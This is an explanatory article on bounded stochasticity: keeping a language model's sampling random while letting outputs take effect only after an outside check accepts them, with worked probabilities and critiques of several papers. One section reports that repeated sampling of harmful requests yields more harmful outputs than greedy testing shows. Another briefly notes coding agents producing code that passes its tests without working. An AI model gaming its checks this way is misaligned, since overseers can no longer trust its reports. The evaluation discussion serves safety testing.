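# Bounded stochasticity: keeping a language model's sampling random while confining its outputs to a checked set

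## What is bounded stochasticity?

Bounded stochasticity is a way of building software around a language model that keeps the model's random sampling but lets an output take effect only if a check outside the model accepts it. A language model produces text piece by piece. At each step it computes which pieces are likely to come next and, in ordinary use, picks one of them at random, so the same request can bring different answers. A developer who needs reliable behaviour can use bounded stochasticity instead of trying to remove this randomness.

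The random draw matters most when a model's output triggers an action. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, uses the example of a customer-support agent, a language model connected to tools that can look up orders, issue refunds or pass a case to a human. A different draw in a chat may only change the wording, but in the support agent, a few different characters turn a command to look up an order into a command to escalate the case.

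### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model works with tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token on the list, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

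*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is a setting called the temperature. The software then selects one token, appends it to the text, and the model computes a new set of scores for the longer text. Engineers call the selecting step decoding.

Sampling is a decoding method in which the software draws the next token at random, using the probabilities given by the formula. Hydari and Iqbal give an example in which the support agent has four candidate actions, each treated as a single token, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The temperature changes their probabilities as follows.

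| Action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one sharpens it. At temperature 2 the agent denies the request about once in thirteen draws, at temperature 1 about once in fifty, and at 0.5 about once in a thousand. Lowering the temperature makes an unlikely output rarer, but its probability never reaches zero because the exponential of any score is positive.

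Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, here the order lookup, instead of sampling at random. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero because it divides by the temperature, so most software uses greedy decoding at that setting.

Greedy decoding removes less variation than users often expect. A company that serves many customers processes their requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly change how the hardware rounds its arithmetic. If two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can swap their order, and the rest of the text then differs. Hydari and Iqbal take this explanation from researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, and add that an agent also uses databases and web pages that change between runs. Conversely, sampling can be repeatable. The "random" numbers come from a deterministic algorithm with a starting value, the seed, so two copies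 of a model with the same seed, input, software and numerical conditions produce the same text.

### Removing randomness and bounding it

Even if greedy decoding always gave the same output, that output could be bad.

Suppose a model can answer a request with only three outputs, each a single token long. Output *a* has probability 0.5, *b* has 0.3 and *c* has 0.2, and only *a* is unsafe. With plain sampling, half of all users get *a*. If the developer switches to greedy decoding, the output becomes entirely predictable, but every user gets *a* because it is the most likely.

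Suppose the developer keeps the sampling and adds a check that rejects *a*. Whenever the model draws *a*, the software discards it and draws again. The chance of ending with *b* is 0.3 for drawing it first, plus 0.5 × 0.3 for drawing one *a* and then *b*, plus 0.5² × 0.3 for drawing two *a*'s and then *b*, and so on, which adds up to 0.3 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.4 for *c*, and the chance of ending with *a* is 0.

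These numbers also follow from a short formula. If *V* is the set of outputs that the check accepts and *p*(*V*) is their total probability, here 0.5, then each accepted output *x* has probability *p*(*x*) / *p*(*V*). This is the model's distribution conditional on passing the check. The check doesn't change the relative probabilities of the accepted outputs, so *b* is still one and a half times as likely as *c*.

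Many systems already drop options and rescale the rest through top-*k* sampling, which keeps only the *k* most likely tokens and samples among them. Unlike a check, top-*k* sampling doesn't test whether an option satisfies a rule, so it can make an unsafe output more likely. In the toy case, top-2 sampling would keep *a* and *b* and return the unsafe output with probability 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, compared with 50% without a filter.

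Because the check rejects some outputs, the system needs an average of 1 / *p*(*V*) draws for each accepted output. That is two in this example, but a request can take many more. Developers therefore set a retry limit, the number of attempts after which the system gives up. With a limit of three, one request in eight (0.5³) ends in abstention, meaning that the system returns nothing. With greedy decoding and the same check, every attempt would produce *a* again, so every request would end in abstention.

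A developer can also apply the rule during generation, at each step blocking any token that would break it. This is called constrained decoding. In the toy case, it yields the same 0.6 and 0.4 without discarding any draws.

### The verified set and the safe set

The check in the toy case rejects exactly the unsafe output, but checks in real systems are not this exact. A real check applies a specification, which is a rule or set of tests that someone has to write. The verified set contains all the outputs the check accepts, and the safe set contains all the outputs that are in fact acceptable. These sets are the same only if the specification captures everything that matters, and the design's value depends on how closely they match.

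Suppose that *c* is also unsafe, in a way that the specification leaves out. The check still rejects *a* and accepts *b* and *c*, so the system still returns *c* with probability 0.4. Each such output is a false acceptance, meaning that it passes the check but lies outside the safe set. The check lowers the total chance of an unsafe output from 0.7 to 0.4, but it doubles the chance of *c* from 0.2 to 0.4, because rejecting *a* redistributes its probability between *b* and *c* in proportion to their original probabilities. More retries would not help, because each accepted draw still has a 0.4 chance of being *c*.

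A check can also be too strict. If it rejects *b* as well as *a*, and *c* is safe after all, the system returns *c* every time, so its output no longer varies, and it needs five draws on average to get *c*. A check that rejects every output prevents all harm, but it leaves the system with nothing to return.

If the verified set lies inside the safe set, no draw can lead to an unsafe output, whatever the temperature. If the verified set includes outputs outside the safe set, the design guarantees only that outputs conform to the specification. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) describe this limit for software development in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*. Tests may establish that a program does its job but miss a security hole. A schema, a template for the form of data, may confirm that all the fields are present without showing that their contents are right, so a correctly formatted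 refund order could still go to the wrong customer.

A pilot in Utah uses a very small verified set to treat patients. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, published by Becker's Hospital Review in October, that the state has approved an AI from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne. The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. This limit does not depend on the model's temperature or training, and the model cannot widen it. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla may provide its AI services "solely as outlined in the Proposal", which the parties can amend only in writing and with all their signatures.

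The list limits the choice of drug but doesn't establish that the patient has acne. A listed cream prescribed for some other rash would be in the verified set but not in the safe one. Doctors cover part of that gap. As part of the check, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after they are made, covering every decision up to the 500th patient and a weekly sample after that. Once the approval stage ends, a prescription can take effect before any doctor has seen it, so doctors can discover a false acceptance but no longer prevent it. The only remaining check in advance is the list, and its restriction to topical treatments probably also limits how much damage a wrong choice can do.

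### Names and older roots

"Bounded stochasticity" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term. The bound limits which outputs may take effect. The phrase is easy to misread as a cap on the amount of randomness, which is what a low temperature provides.

Matthew Thompson, an independent researcher, described the idea in a December 2025 paper on AI systems that write code, and called it "bounded indeterminacy". Thompson writes that the architecture "confines exploration within logical safety bounds" without eliminating the randomness of the language model that proposes outputs. Thompson values this randomness as a source of creativity and varied solutions, and wants safety to come from the system around the model instead of from training the model itself. The paper offers a vocabulary and a set of formal conditions for something engineers were already beginning to build, and does not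 claim a new algorithm.

Others soon introduced related terms. Mandl and colleagues write of "controlled non-determinism", in which a process may vary freely within a defined region but its output must pass a fixed check before leaving it. Srinivasan (2026), in *A Methodology for Selecting and Composing Runtime Architecture Patterns*, calls the point at which a model's proposal becomes an action of the system the "stochastic-deterministic boundary". The emphasis differs, but in each version a random component generates a proposal and something outside that component determines whether it is accepted.

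That arrangement is older than language models. One precedent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. The program has to explore, often at random, and some of the actions it tries may be dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2018) put a component called a shield between the program and its environment. They compute the shield in advance from a safety rule in formal logic and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can either offer the program only safe actions or replace a chosen action that would break the rule. The program can still explore freely within those limits. The guarantee holds only as far as the simplified model is right about the dangers, so here too a verified action may be unsafe.

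Control engineers had met the same problem with software too complicated to verify, whether or not it was random. Lui Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performing controller with one simple enough for engineers to establish that it is reliable. The complex controller normally operates the aircraft or plant, while decision logic monitors the system's state and switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the region from which the simple one can recover it. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. Unlike the toy case, Simplex keeps a safe fallback ready for when the complex controller is rejected, because an aircraft in flight cannot abstain and may have no time for another draw.

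Thompson himself credits Mark Burgess, who worked on the upkeep of large computer networks. Machines in such a network drift from their intended setup as users change settings, disks fill up, and programs crash, in an order no administrator can foresee. In *A Site Configuration Engine* (1995) and *Computer Immunology* (1998), Burgess proposed describing the desired end state instead of prescribing a sequence of steps. A maintenance program compares each machine with the description, repairs what deviates, and leaves the machine alone once it conforms. Burgess called this property convergence. Repeating the procedure brings a machine to the same end state from many different starting points, so the administrator doesn't need to know what caused the deviation. A check on a language model likewise tests an output without regard to how it was produced, although it usually discards a bad output,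 whereas Burgess's program would repair a bad machine.

Burgess later generalised the approach into promise theory, beginning with a 2005 paper. The theory treats every component of a system as autonomous. A component can promise only its own behaviour, and those who depend on it must assess for themselves whether it keeps its promises. The theory fits language models closely, because a developer can instruct a model to follow a rule, and the model may usually do so, but the instruction does not guarantee that the next randomly sampled output will comply. The developer can make a firmer promise about the check, whose behaviour can be inspected, and about what the system will do with an output that fails it.

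## Why keep the randomness?

A check also works on greedy output, so a developer could turn sampling off and still reject any output that breaks the rule. The main arguments for keeping sampling are that it makes retries useful, finds answers that a single attempt misses, and gives variety when several answers are acceptable.

### Retries need variation

A retry is useful only if it can produce a different output. In the toy case, greedy decoding returned the same rejected output every time, while sampling gave each attempt a new chance to pass the check.

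Software can get a different output by changing the prompt instead of sampling at random. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model, run at temperature zero in all the experiments, writes programs for business tasks. When a program fails validation, the system asks for another and includes the error in the request. A good error message may guide the next attempt better than chance would. But some checks report only that an output failed. If a greedy model repeats its mistake under the new prompt, running that prompt again will produce the same mistake, whereas a random draw can avoid it even without an explanation of what went wrong.

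### What many attempts find

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which made repeated sampling widely known, measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one sample and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

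If each sample solves a given problem with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* samples solves it is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

The model's chance of solving a problem must have varied widely across the benchmark, with many problems that it almost never solved. If each sample had the same 15.9% chance of solving any given problem, twenty samples would have solved about 97% of the problems, but 44% remained unsolved after 250. Repeated sampling helps when the model already gives a correct answer some probability, and it does little for the other problems.

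These are old figures for a model that others have since overtaken. The possible gain also shrinks as models improve, since a model that solves 90% of problems on the first attempt can gain at most 10 percentage points.

More samples help only if there is a way to pick out a correct one. Brown and colleagues found that higher coverage directly improved performance in coding and formal proofs, where software can verify an answer. Without such a check, developers often take a majority vote among the samples, a method called self-consistency.

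*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the vote with a question that has two possible answers, where each sample is right with probability 0.6. The majority of nine samples is right with probability 0.73. Greedy decoding may still get the question wrong, because the probability of the right answer can be spread over several wordings. If the right answer is yes, and "No" has probability 0.4, "Yes" 0.35 and "Certainly" 0.25, greedy decoding outputs "No" even though the two wordings of yes have a combined probability of 0.6.

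A vote strengthens whatever the model tends to answer, including its errors. If each sample has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of nine is right 27% of the time, which is worse than a single draw. But there is a 99% chance that at least one of the nine is right, and a reliable check would find it. So when the correct answer is in the minority, sampling is much more useful with a check than with a vote.

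### Where several answers are acceptable

Randomness is useful for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing a summary, a product name or a computer program. A user who asks for another suggestion wants a different one. When a task has only one right answer, such as reading the date from an invoice, any variation is an error. Joshi and colleagues cite Holtzman and colleagues, who found that greedy decoding often produces repetitive text and that sampling among the likelier tokens comes closer to human writing in diversity and quality.

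Variety doesn't always require random sampling. A user can ask for ten product names in a single request, and even with greedy decoding a model will usually list ten different ones. Sampling matters more for long outputs, where the model has to write out each alternative in full before anyone can compare them.

Joshi and colleagues tested this on summaries of news articles, with instructions that set the length, the style and the points to include. For each article, the software generated eight candidates at a temperature of 0.7, kept those that best met the instructions, and chose the one with the best content. They report that, compared with greedy decoding, the share of fully successful summaries rose from 48% to 64% for LLaMA-3 and from 49% to 68% for Mixtral-8×22B. The small model Phi-2 improved only from 30% to 35%, presumably because it rarely wrote a good candidate.

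The size of these gains is doubtful. The paper's text reports 10 to 13 points for the stronger models, but its table shows 16 and 19. The experiment also favours selection, because it used the same scores to choose a candidate and to judge whether that candidate succeeded. One of those scores compares the candidate with a human-written summary, which a system in ordinary use would not have.

### Variation that nobody chose

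A developer can control the variation that sampling introduces, but doesn't choose the rounding differences that make outputs vary even at temperature zero.

Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Each addition may round the result, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

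Thinking Machines Lab attributes the varying outputs mainly to changes in the number of requests in a batch. When that number changes, the software divides long sums among the cores of the graphics processor (GPU) differently, which changes the order of addition. The lab rejects the common explanation that the main cause is the GPU doing many calculations at once and adding up the results in whatever order they finish. When its researchers multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU, they got exactly the same result every time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same outputs, but users cannot control how many other people are using the server, so the variation looks random to them.

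Joshi and colleagues show how such a small disturbance can matter. A model is completing the sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", and gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Greedy decoding picks "eggs". In another batch, rounding changes the probabilities to 0.499 and 0.500, and greedy decoding picks "butter". Every later token then depends on a different ingredient. With sampling at temperature 1, the same change would only lower the chance of drawing "eggs" from 50.0% to 49.9%.

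Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in the other eight.

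Both descriptions of the birthplace are true, but such differences can have more serious consequences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the batch size, GPU count or GPU version can significantly change greedy outputs. The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, because a rounding difference at an early token can lead to a different chain and sometimes a different answer.

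Numerical variation is a poor substitute for sampling when a system has to retry. All 1,000 texts in the Feynman test began with the same 102 tokens, so a check that rejected one text for something in those tokens would have rejected them all.

### The attack on deterministic inference

*Stochastic CHAOS* is a long polemic against making models deterministic. Its most useful contribution is to separate three kinds of stability:

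- **Bitwise determinism** means that the same input always brings exactly the same output.
- **Distributional reproducibility** means that individual outputs may differ, but each kind of output appears about as often whenever someone repeats the test.
- **Semantic stability** means that the wording may change while the meaning or the result of the task stays the same.

Bounded stochasticity keeps sampling random but aims to ensure that every output that takes effect satisfies the specification. Joshi and colleagues go much further, claiming that deterministic inference "kills" a model's ability to express uncertainty, makes some of its abilities disappear and leaves its safety training brittle.

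Their strongest argument is that safety tests can miss risks when they check only the greedy output. Suppose a harmful request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful output each time it is sampled, and the greedy output is harmless. A tester who looks only at the greedy output records no risk, but a user who asks sixteen times has about a 15% chance of receiving at least one harmful output, by the same formula that gives the benefit of repeated sampling.

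The paper compares a single greedy output with eight samples on collections of harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that led to a harmful output for four of the paper's seven models.

| Model | One greedy output | At least one of eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 30% | 55% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% |

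On these figures, a greedy test misses the largest share of risk in the models that look safest on it. But the paper attributes this pattern to "our simulations", so the numbers can't serve as measured failure rates for the models named.

Even if the table's figures are accurate, they compare one greedy output with eight sampled ones. The chance that at least one of eight samples is harmful is at most eight times the average chance for a single sample. For LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, 32% across eight samples therefore implies an average of at least 4% per sample, so the single-sample rate could be lower than the greedy rate of 6%. The table illustrates the danger from a user who can keep asking for new outputs, but it doesn't establish that a single sampled output is more likely to be harmful than the greedy one.

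The experiments on ability have similar problems. In a test of reasoning, the share of questions that DeepSeek-R1-Distill solved rises from 67% with greedy decoding to 82% with sixteen samples. The paper describes these values, too, as simulated. It also counts a question as solved if any of the sixteen samples is right, and one of its three question sets consists of yes-or-no questions, nearly all of which would count as solved with sixteen random guesses each.

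Another experiment compared greedy decoding with a majority vote when models classified short texts by sentiment or sarcasm. The chart of accuracy against the number of samples is labeled "Placeholder". The text suggests a gain of about 20 points for LLaMA-3 8B on sentiment, but a later chart shows about 6.

A fairer comparison in the paper uses four established language tests and 17 models. Joshi and colleagues reworded the questions without changing the right answers, then compared one greedy output with a majority vote of ten samples, so that each method gave a single answer. On the reworded questions, GPT-4o kept 87% to 93% of its original accuracy with the vote and 75% to 84% with greedy decoding. Most other models also did better with the vote, though Vicuna-7B did worse on the sentiment test. The result fits what is known about voting, but given the state of the paper's other data,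 someone else needs to repeat the experiment.

None of these experiments is evidence against fixing the arithmetic. Joshi and colleagues first separate numerical variation from sampling, but in their experiments they treat "deterministic inference" as greedy decoding. A developer can fix the arithmetic and still sample. Ten samples drawn with ten recorded seeds would then give the same ten texts, and the same vote, on every run, so the system would be bitwise deterministic and still keep the gains from voting.

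Safety testers should use the same decoding method as the deployed system and draw as many samples as a determined user could obtain. This lesson holds even without the simulated data.

### The case for determinism

Thinking Machines Lab aims to eliminate the numerical variation by making the order of additions independent of the batch. With that change, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. The change also slowed generation. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first deterministic version, and 42 with an improved component. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the method into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

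Debugging is one reason to remove the randomness anyway. If an engineer changes a line of code and the output changes too, the engineer needs to know whether the new line caused it. An investigator reconstructing a past failure also needs repeatable outputs. Joshi and colleagues accept both uses, although their paper's title suggests otherwise.

Another reason comes from reinforcement learning. Usually, one program generates the language model's outputs and another calculates how to adjust the model's weights. If their arithmetic differs, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, so the model is in effect trained on the outputs of a slightly different model.

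In a training run by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through when nobody corrected for this mismatch. Training went smoothly once the two pieces of software agreed exactly, though a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse. This kind of training still relies on the model trying different outputs, so exact arithmetic and deliberate sampling are compatible.

Greedy decoding has a security advantage that *Stochastic CHAOS* underplays. If the deployed system always uses it and the arithmetic is fixed, each prompt always produces the same output. A tester who has seen that output knows what every user with the same prompt will get, and an attacker gains nothing by repeating a prompt. The attacker can still reword the request, and a wording that works once will work every time.

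Trooskens and colleagues take determinism further by moving most of the model's work to the design stage. They argue that the procedures many companies repeat thousands of times a day need intelligence only when they are being designed. In their system, the model writes a function of 20 to 50 lines that fits into a template engineers have already tested. The program must pass four stages of validation: a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run in isolation, and a comparison of its outputs with known correct ones. The company then runs it as ordinary software.

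They tested the approach on 400 tasks that required choosing the right software function and filling in its inputs. It completed 96% of them without using the model at run time. Generating the programs took 9,600 tokens, while calling the model directly would use roughly 550 per transaction. The approach therefore uses fewer tokens in total after about 17 transactions, and for 1,000 transactions it uses one fifty-seventh as many.

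Some versions of the system still use the model. A second test used 5,680 invoices with poor scans and hundreds of different layouts, which fixed rules handle badly. The program controlled the order of the steps but called the model to read the fields. It extracted 80.0% of the key fields correctly, the same as calling the model directly. Fixing the order of the steps made the process easier to audit but did not improve its accuracy.

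Mandl and colleagues place Compiled AI at one end of their scheme, where all the variation ends before the system goes into use. This helps with checking, because a developer can spend hours testing one program, whereas a check on each new output may have to finish in seconds. But the program will receive inputs that its tests did not include, and it can't try another approach when it fails on one. The method suits stable, well-specified procedures better than open-ended requests.

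### Reproducible and acceptable

Much of this dispute comes from confusing reproducibility with reliable acceptability. A system is reproducible if the same input always produces the same output. It is reliably acceptable if the outputs that take effect are always in the safe set, even if they vary.

Greedy decoding in the toy case gave every user the same unsafe output, and an ordinary program can fail in the same way. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days but its program sets the limit at 13, the program will refuse every customer who tries to return an item on day 20. Reproducibility will help an engineer find the mistake, but it also means the program will repeat the mistake until someone fixes it.

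A model asked to write a sorting function may produce a different one each time, but the differences need not matter if the check reliably rejects the faulty ones. Mandl and colleagues call two results process-equivalent if they agree in every property that later steps use. For a change to a program, these properties might include its tested behaviour, its interfaces and the outside software it depends on.

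Two accepted results are not necessarily equivalent in this sense. Two versions of the function could both pass even if only one relies on an outside library. A developer who also needs the results to match in that respect must write a narrower specification or allow the model less freedom.

Unlike the generator, the check must be consistent, so Mandl and colleagues fix the conditions for acceptance before the model starts work. If the check could return different results for the same output, every retry would give a bad output another chance to pass.

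## How does generating, checking and retrying work?

Thompson extends the retry loop from the toy case to tasks with several steps, such as writing tests for a program and then the program itself. In many coding agents, the model determines when a step is finished. Thompson blames this for failures such as code that passes its tests without doing what it should, and uses ordinary software to make that decision instead.

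### Two states and one transaction

The software keeps two records, so Thompson calls the design a dual-state architecture. The workflow state records which checks have passed. The environment state holds everything else, including the model's latest output and its context. The context consists of the task description, the accepted results of earlier steps and any messages about failed attempts.

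A model can write too many different texts for anyone to plan for every environment state, but there are few enough workflow states to plan for each one. Five checks, for example, have at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations of passed and not passed. If the checks must be passed in a fixed order, only six combinations can occur, from none passed to all five.

Each step joins a generator and a check into what Thompson calls an atomic action pair. "Atomic" here means that no later step can use an output until the check has accepted it, much as an atomic transaction in a database happens completely or not at all. The check returns a verdict and, if it rejects the output, a message about what went wrong.

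A run proceeds as follows:

1. The software picks a step whose earlier steps have all passed.
2. It builds a prompt from the context, and the model generates an output.
3. The check tests the output.
4. If the check accepts it, the software updates the workflow state, stores the output for later steps, sets the failure count back to zero and returns to 1.
5. If the check rejects it, the workflow state stays as it was. The software adds the message to the context, counts one more failure and returns to 2, unless it has reached the retry limit.

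The run ends when every check has passed or a step has used up its attempts. The software then reports the final workflow state and whether that was the goal.

Thompson's worked example is a stack, a list from which a program always removes the newest item first. The model's first version does not handle removing an item from an empty stack, so the check fails with the error "pop from empty list". The software repeats the request, adding this message and an instruction to fix the program. The second version handles the empty case and passes. The software keeps the rejected version in an archive, where an engineer can inspect it.

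### What holds by construction

No output enters the workflow unless it has passed its check, because the software changes the workflow state only after a pass. This guarantee does not depend on the model. It would hold even for a program that generated random characters, although nearly every run would end in abstention.

The proof requires the check to be consistent, but real checks are only nearly so. The check in Thompson's experiments stopped any program that ran for more than 60 seconds, so a slow program might pass on an idle computer and fail on a busy one. Thompson also allows a human reviewer to serve as a check, and people do not always judge the same text the same way twice.

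The guarantee also doesn't depend on how good the check is. Thompson prints sample code for a check that runs a set of tests on a program. If the tests are written as functions, as they are in the stack example, the printed code loads them but never calls them, so it would accept any program that loads without an error. The formal guarantee would still hold, since every accepted output would have passed its check. Thompson may have used different code in the experiments, but this mistake is easy to make and the proof doesn't prevent it.

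### How many attempts are enough?

Thompson also wants assurance that some output will eventually pass. This requires assuming that, in every valid context, the chance that the model's next output passes the check is at least some fixed number *ε* (epsilon) greater than zero.

Under that assumption, the first attempt fails with a probability of at most 1 − *ε*. If it does fail, the second attempt also fails with a probability of at most 1 − *ε*, because the assumption covers the new context too. The chance that *R* attempts in a row all fail is therefore at most

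(1 − *ε*)ᴿ

which shrinks towards zero as *R* grows. The attempts need not be independent of each other. The bound needs only that the chance of passing never falls below *ε*, whatever has gone wrong before.

A workflow with *K* steps succeeds only if every step does. The probability of that is at least (1 − (1 − *ε*)ᴿ)ᴷ. To make it at least *δ* (delta), the developer needs 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᴿ to be at least *δ*^(1/*K*). Rearranging and taking logarithms gives the retry limit:

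*R* ≥ ln(1 − *δ*^(1/*K*)) / ln(1 − *ε*)

The inequality changes direction in the last step because ln(1 − *ε*) is negative.

Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of passing, the workflow has five steps, and the developer wants 99% of runs to finish. The fifth root of 0.99 is about 0.9980, so each step may fail only about once in 500 runs. The formula gives 17.4, which rounds up to a limit of 18 attempts per step. The table shows how this limit changes for the same 99% target.

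| Chance of passing per attempt | Attempts per step, 5 steps | Attempts per step, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 9 | 13 |
| 30% | 18 | 24 |
| 10% | 59 | 81 |
| 3% | 204 | 280 |

The limit rises only slightly as a workflow gets longer, but much more if the generator is weaker. Few steps reach the limit. If each attempt has a 30% chance of passing, a step needs 3.3 attempts on average, so the five-step workflow would typically take about 17 generations, although the worst case is 90. With only three attempts per step, 12% of runs would finish under the same assumption, instead of 99%.

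The formula counts every output that passes the check, including wrong ones. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are correct and pass, another 2% are wrong and pass, and the check rejects the rest. A single attempt returns a wrong output 2% of the time. With up to 18 attempts, the system returns an output in 90% of runs, but it returns a wrong one in 15% of all runs. Retrying turns most abstentions into correct answers and some into errors. If a request is beyond the model's ability, so that only wrong outputs can pass, each additional attempt increases the chance of returning an error.

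A developer also cannot take *ε* from an average over different requests. If a 30% average covers both easy and hard requests, as in Brown and colleagues' benchmark, 18 attempts will be far too many for the easy requests and far too few for the hard ones.

### When failures stay in the prompt

In Thompson's design, each rejection adds an error message to the context, so the model retries with a different prompt. Thompson expects this to help because the message identifies what to fix. On this view, the worst case is that the message doesn't help and the chance of passing stays the same, so the bound above is conservative.

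Retrying can also lower the chance of success, because a prompt full of broken programs may make another broken program more likely. The bound stays mathematically correct, since its assumption covers every context, but a developer who measures the success rate on first attempts may be using too high a rate. Suppose the chance of passing is 30% on the original prompt and drops to 5% once the prompt contains a failure. Eighteen attempts would still leave 29% of steps unfinished, and only 18% of five-step workflows would succeed.

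The software can avoid this by retrying as in the toy case, with the original prompt and no trace of the failure. Researchers call this blind or independent resampling. Every attempt has the same chance of passing, so the developer needs to know only how the model performs on the original prompt. But the model loses any help the error message might have given, so whether blind resampling is the better choice depends on how much feedback helps.

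### Thompson's experiment

Thompson tested the loop with 13 models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model's network) on three programming tasks. The tasks were to write a cache that discards the least recently used item when full (an LRU cache), a template engine that fills gaps in a text with supplied values, and a password validator whose rules required some arithmetic, including prime numbers. Each model had 50 trials per task at a temperature of 0.7. Thompson compared a single attempt with a loop that had a retry limit of 3. The loop's check ran the program against tests written for the task and returned the errors.

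The largest gain was StarCoder2's on the password validator, from 0% to 66%, and many other gains were also large. Thompson puts the compute required at only 1.2 to 2.1 times that of a single attempt.

But a model with several attempts should beat a model with one, even if the feedback is worthless. Thompson's comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts. The repeated-sampling formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, allows a rough separation because it gives the expected success rate for *n* independent attempts from each single-attempt rate *p*. A limit of 3 could mean three attempts or a first attempt and three retries. Thompson's proofs count attempts, but the results list an average of 3.94 "retries" for a model that never succeeded, which fits four attempts better. The last column therefore gives predictions for both three and four attempts.

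| Model and task | One attempt | Retries with feedback | Predicted for independent resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 15B, password | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, template | 8% | 42% | 22–28% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, LRU cache | 48% | 98% | 86–93% |
| Yi-Coder 9B, template | 56% | 98% | 91–96% |
| Granite-Code 8B, template | 50% | 76% | 88–94% |
| Yi-Coder 1.5B, password | 24% | 36% | 56–67% |
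| Phi4-Mini 3.8B, LRU cache | 60% | 58% | 94–97% |

Extra attempts alone would explain nearly all of Yi-Coder 9B's rise from 56% to 98%, and the same is true of most of the results not shown here. Granite-Code 8B did worse with feedback than expected from starting afresh each time, though with only 50 trials this could be chance. Its true success rate on a single attempt might be as low as 37%, in which case three independent attempts would succeed about 75% of the time.

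Chance can't explain Phi4-Mini's results on the cache task. The model passed on 60% of single attempts and 58% of runs with retries, so retrying seems to have rescued almost no failed attempts. Thompson suggests that the model overfits to the feedback or follows instructions less well after an error. In terms of the theory, *ε* was about 0.6 for the original prompt and close to zero once the prompt contained a failure.

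On the password task, by contrast, feedback must have produced most of StarCoder2's gain, if the figures are right. A model that never passes cannot benefit from independent attempts. StarCoder2 failed 50 times out of 50, so its true pass rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%, but even at that rate four independent attempts would succeed only a quarter of the time.

The retry count casts some doubt on these results. Thompson reports an average of 0.84 retries per run. If no first attempt passed, each of the 33 successful runs needed at least one retry and each of the 17 failed runs should have used at least two, for an average of at least 1.34. Either some failed runs stopped early or some runs passed on the first attempt. None of the 50 single attempts passed, so if first attempts did pass in the loop, something other than feedback had changed between the two conditions.

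The figures for Yi-Coder 9B contain another discrepancy. On the template task, the paper reports success rates of 56% for a single attempt and 98% with retries. AtomicGuard's *A Dual-State Agent Framework for reliable LLM code generation with guard-validated loops*, the download page for Thompson's software, gives 35% and 90%. It also reports 50 trials, but 35% of 50 trials would be 17.5 successes. Retrying raises the success rate in both sources, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

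Thompson's efficiency comparison unfairly favours the feedback loop. It compares the loop, which uses the equivalent of 1.2 to 1.6 attempts with the more capable models, with drawing five independent samples. But software that has a check can stop resampling once a sample passes, as the feedback loop does. At a 56% success rate and a limit of four attempts, resampling would use 1.7 attempts on average. Yi-Coder 9B used 1.9 with feedback, and its later prompts were longer.

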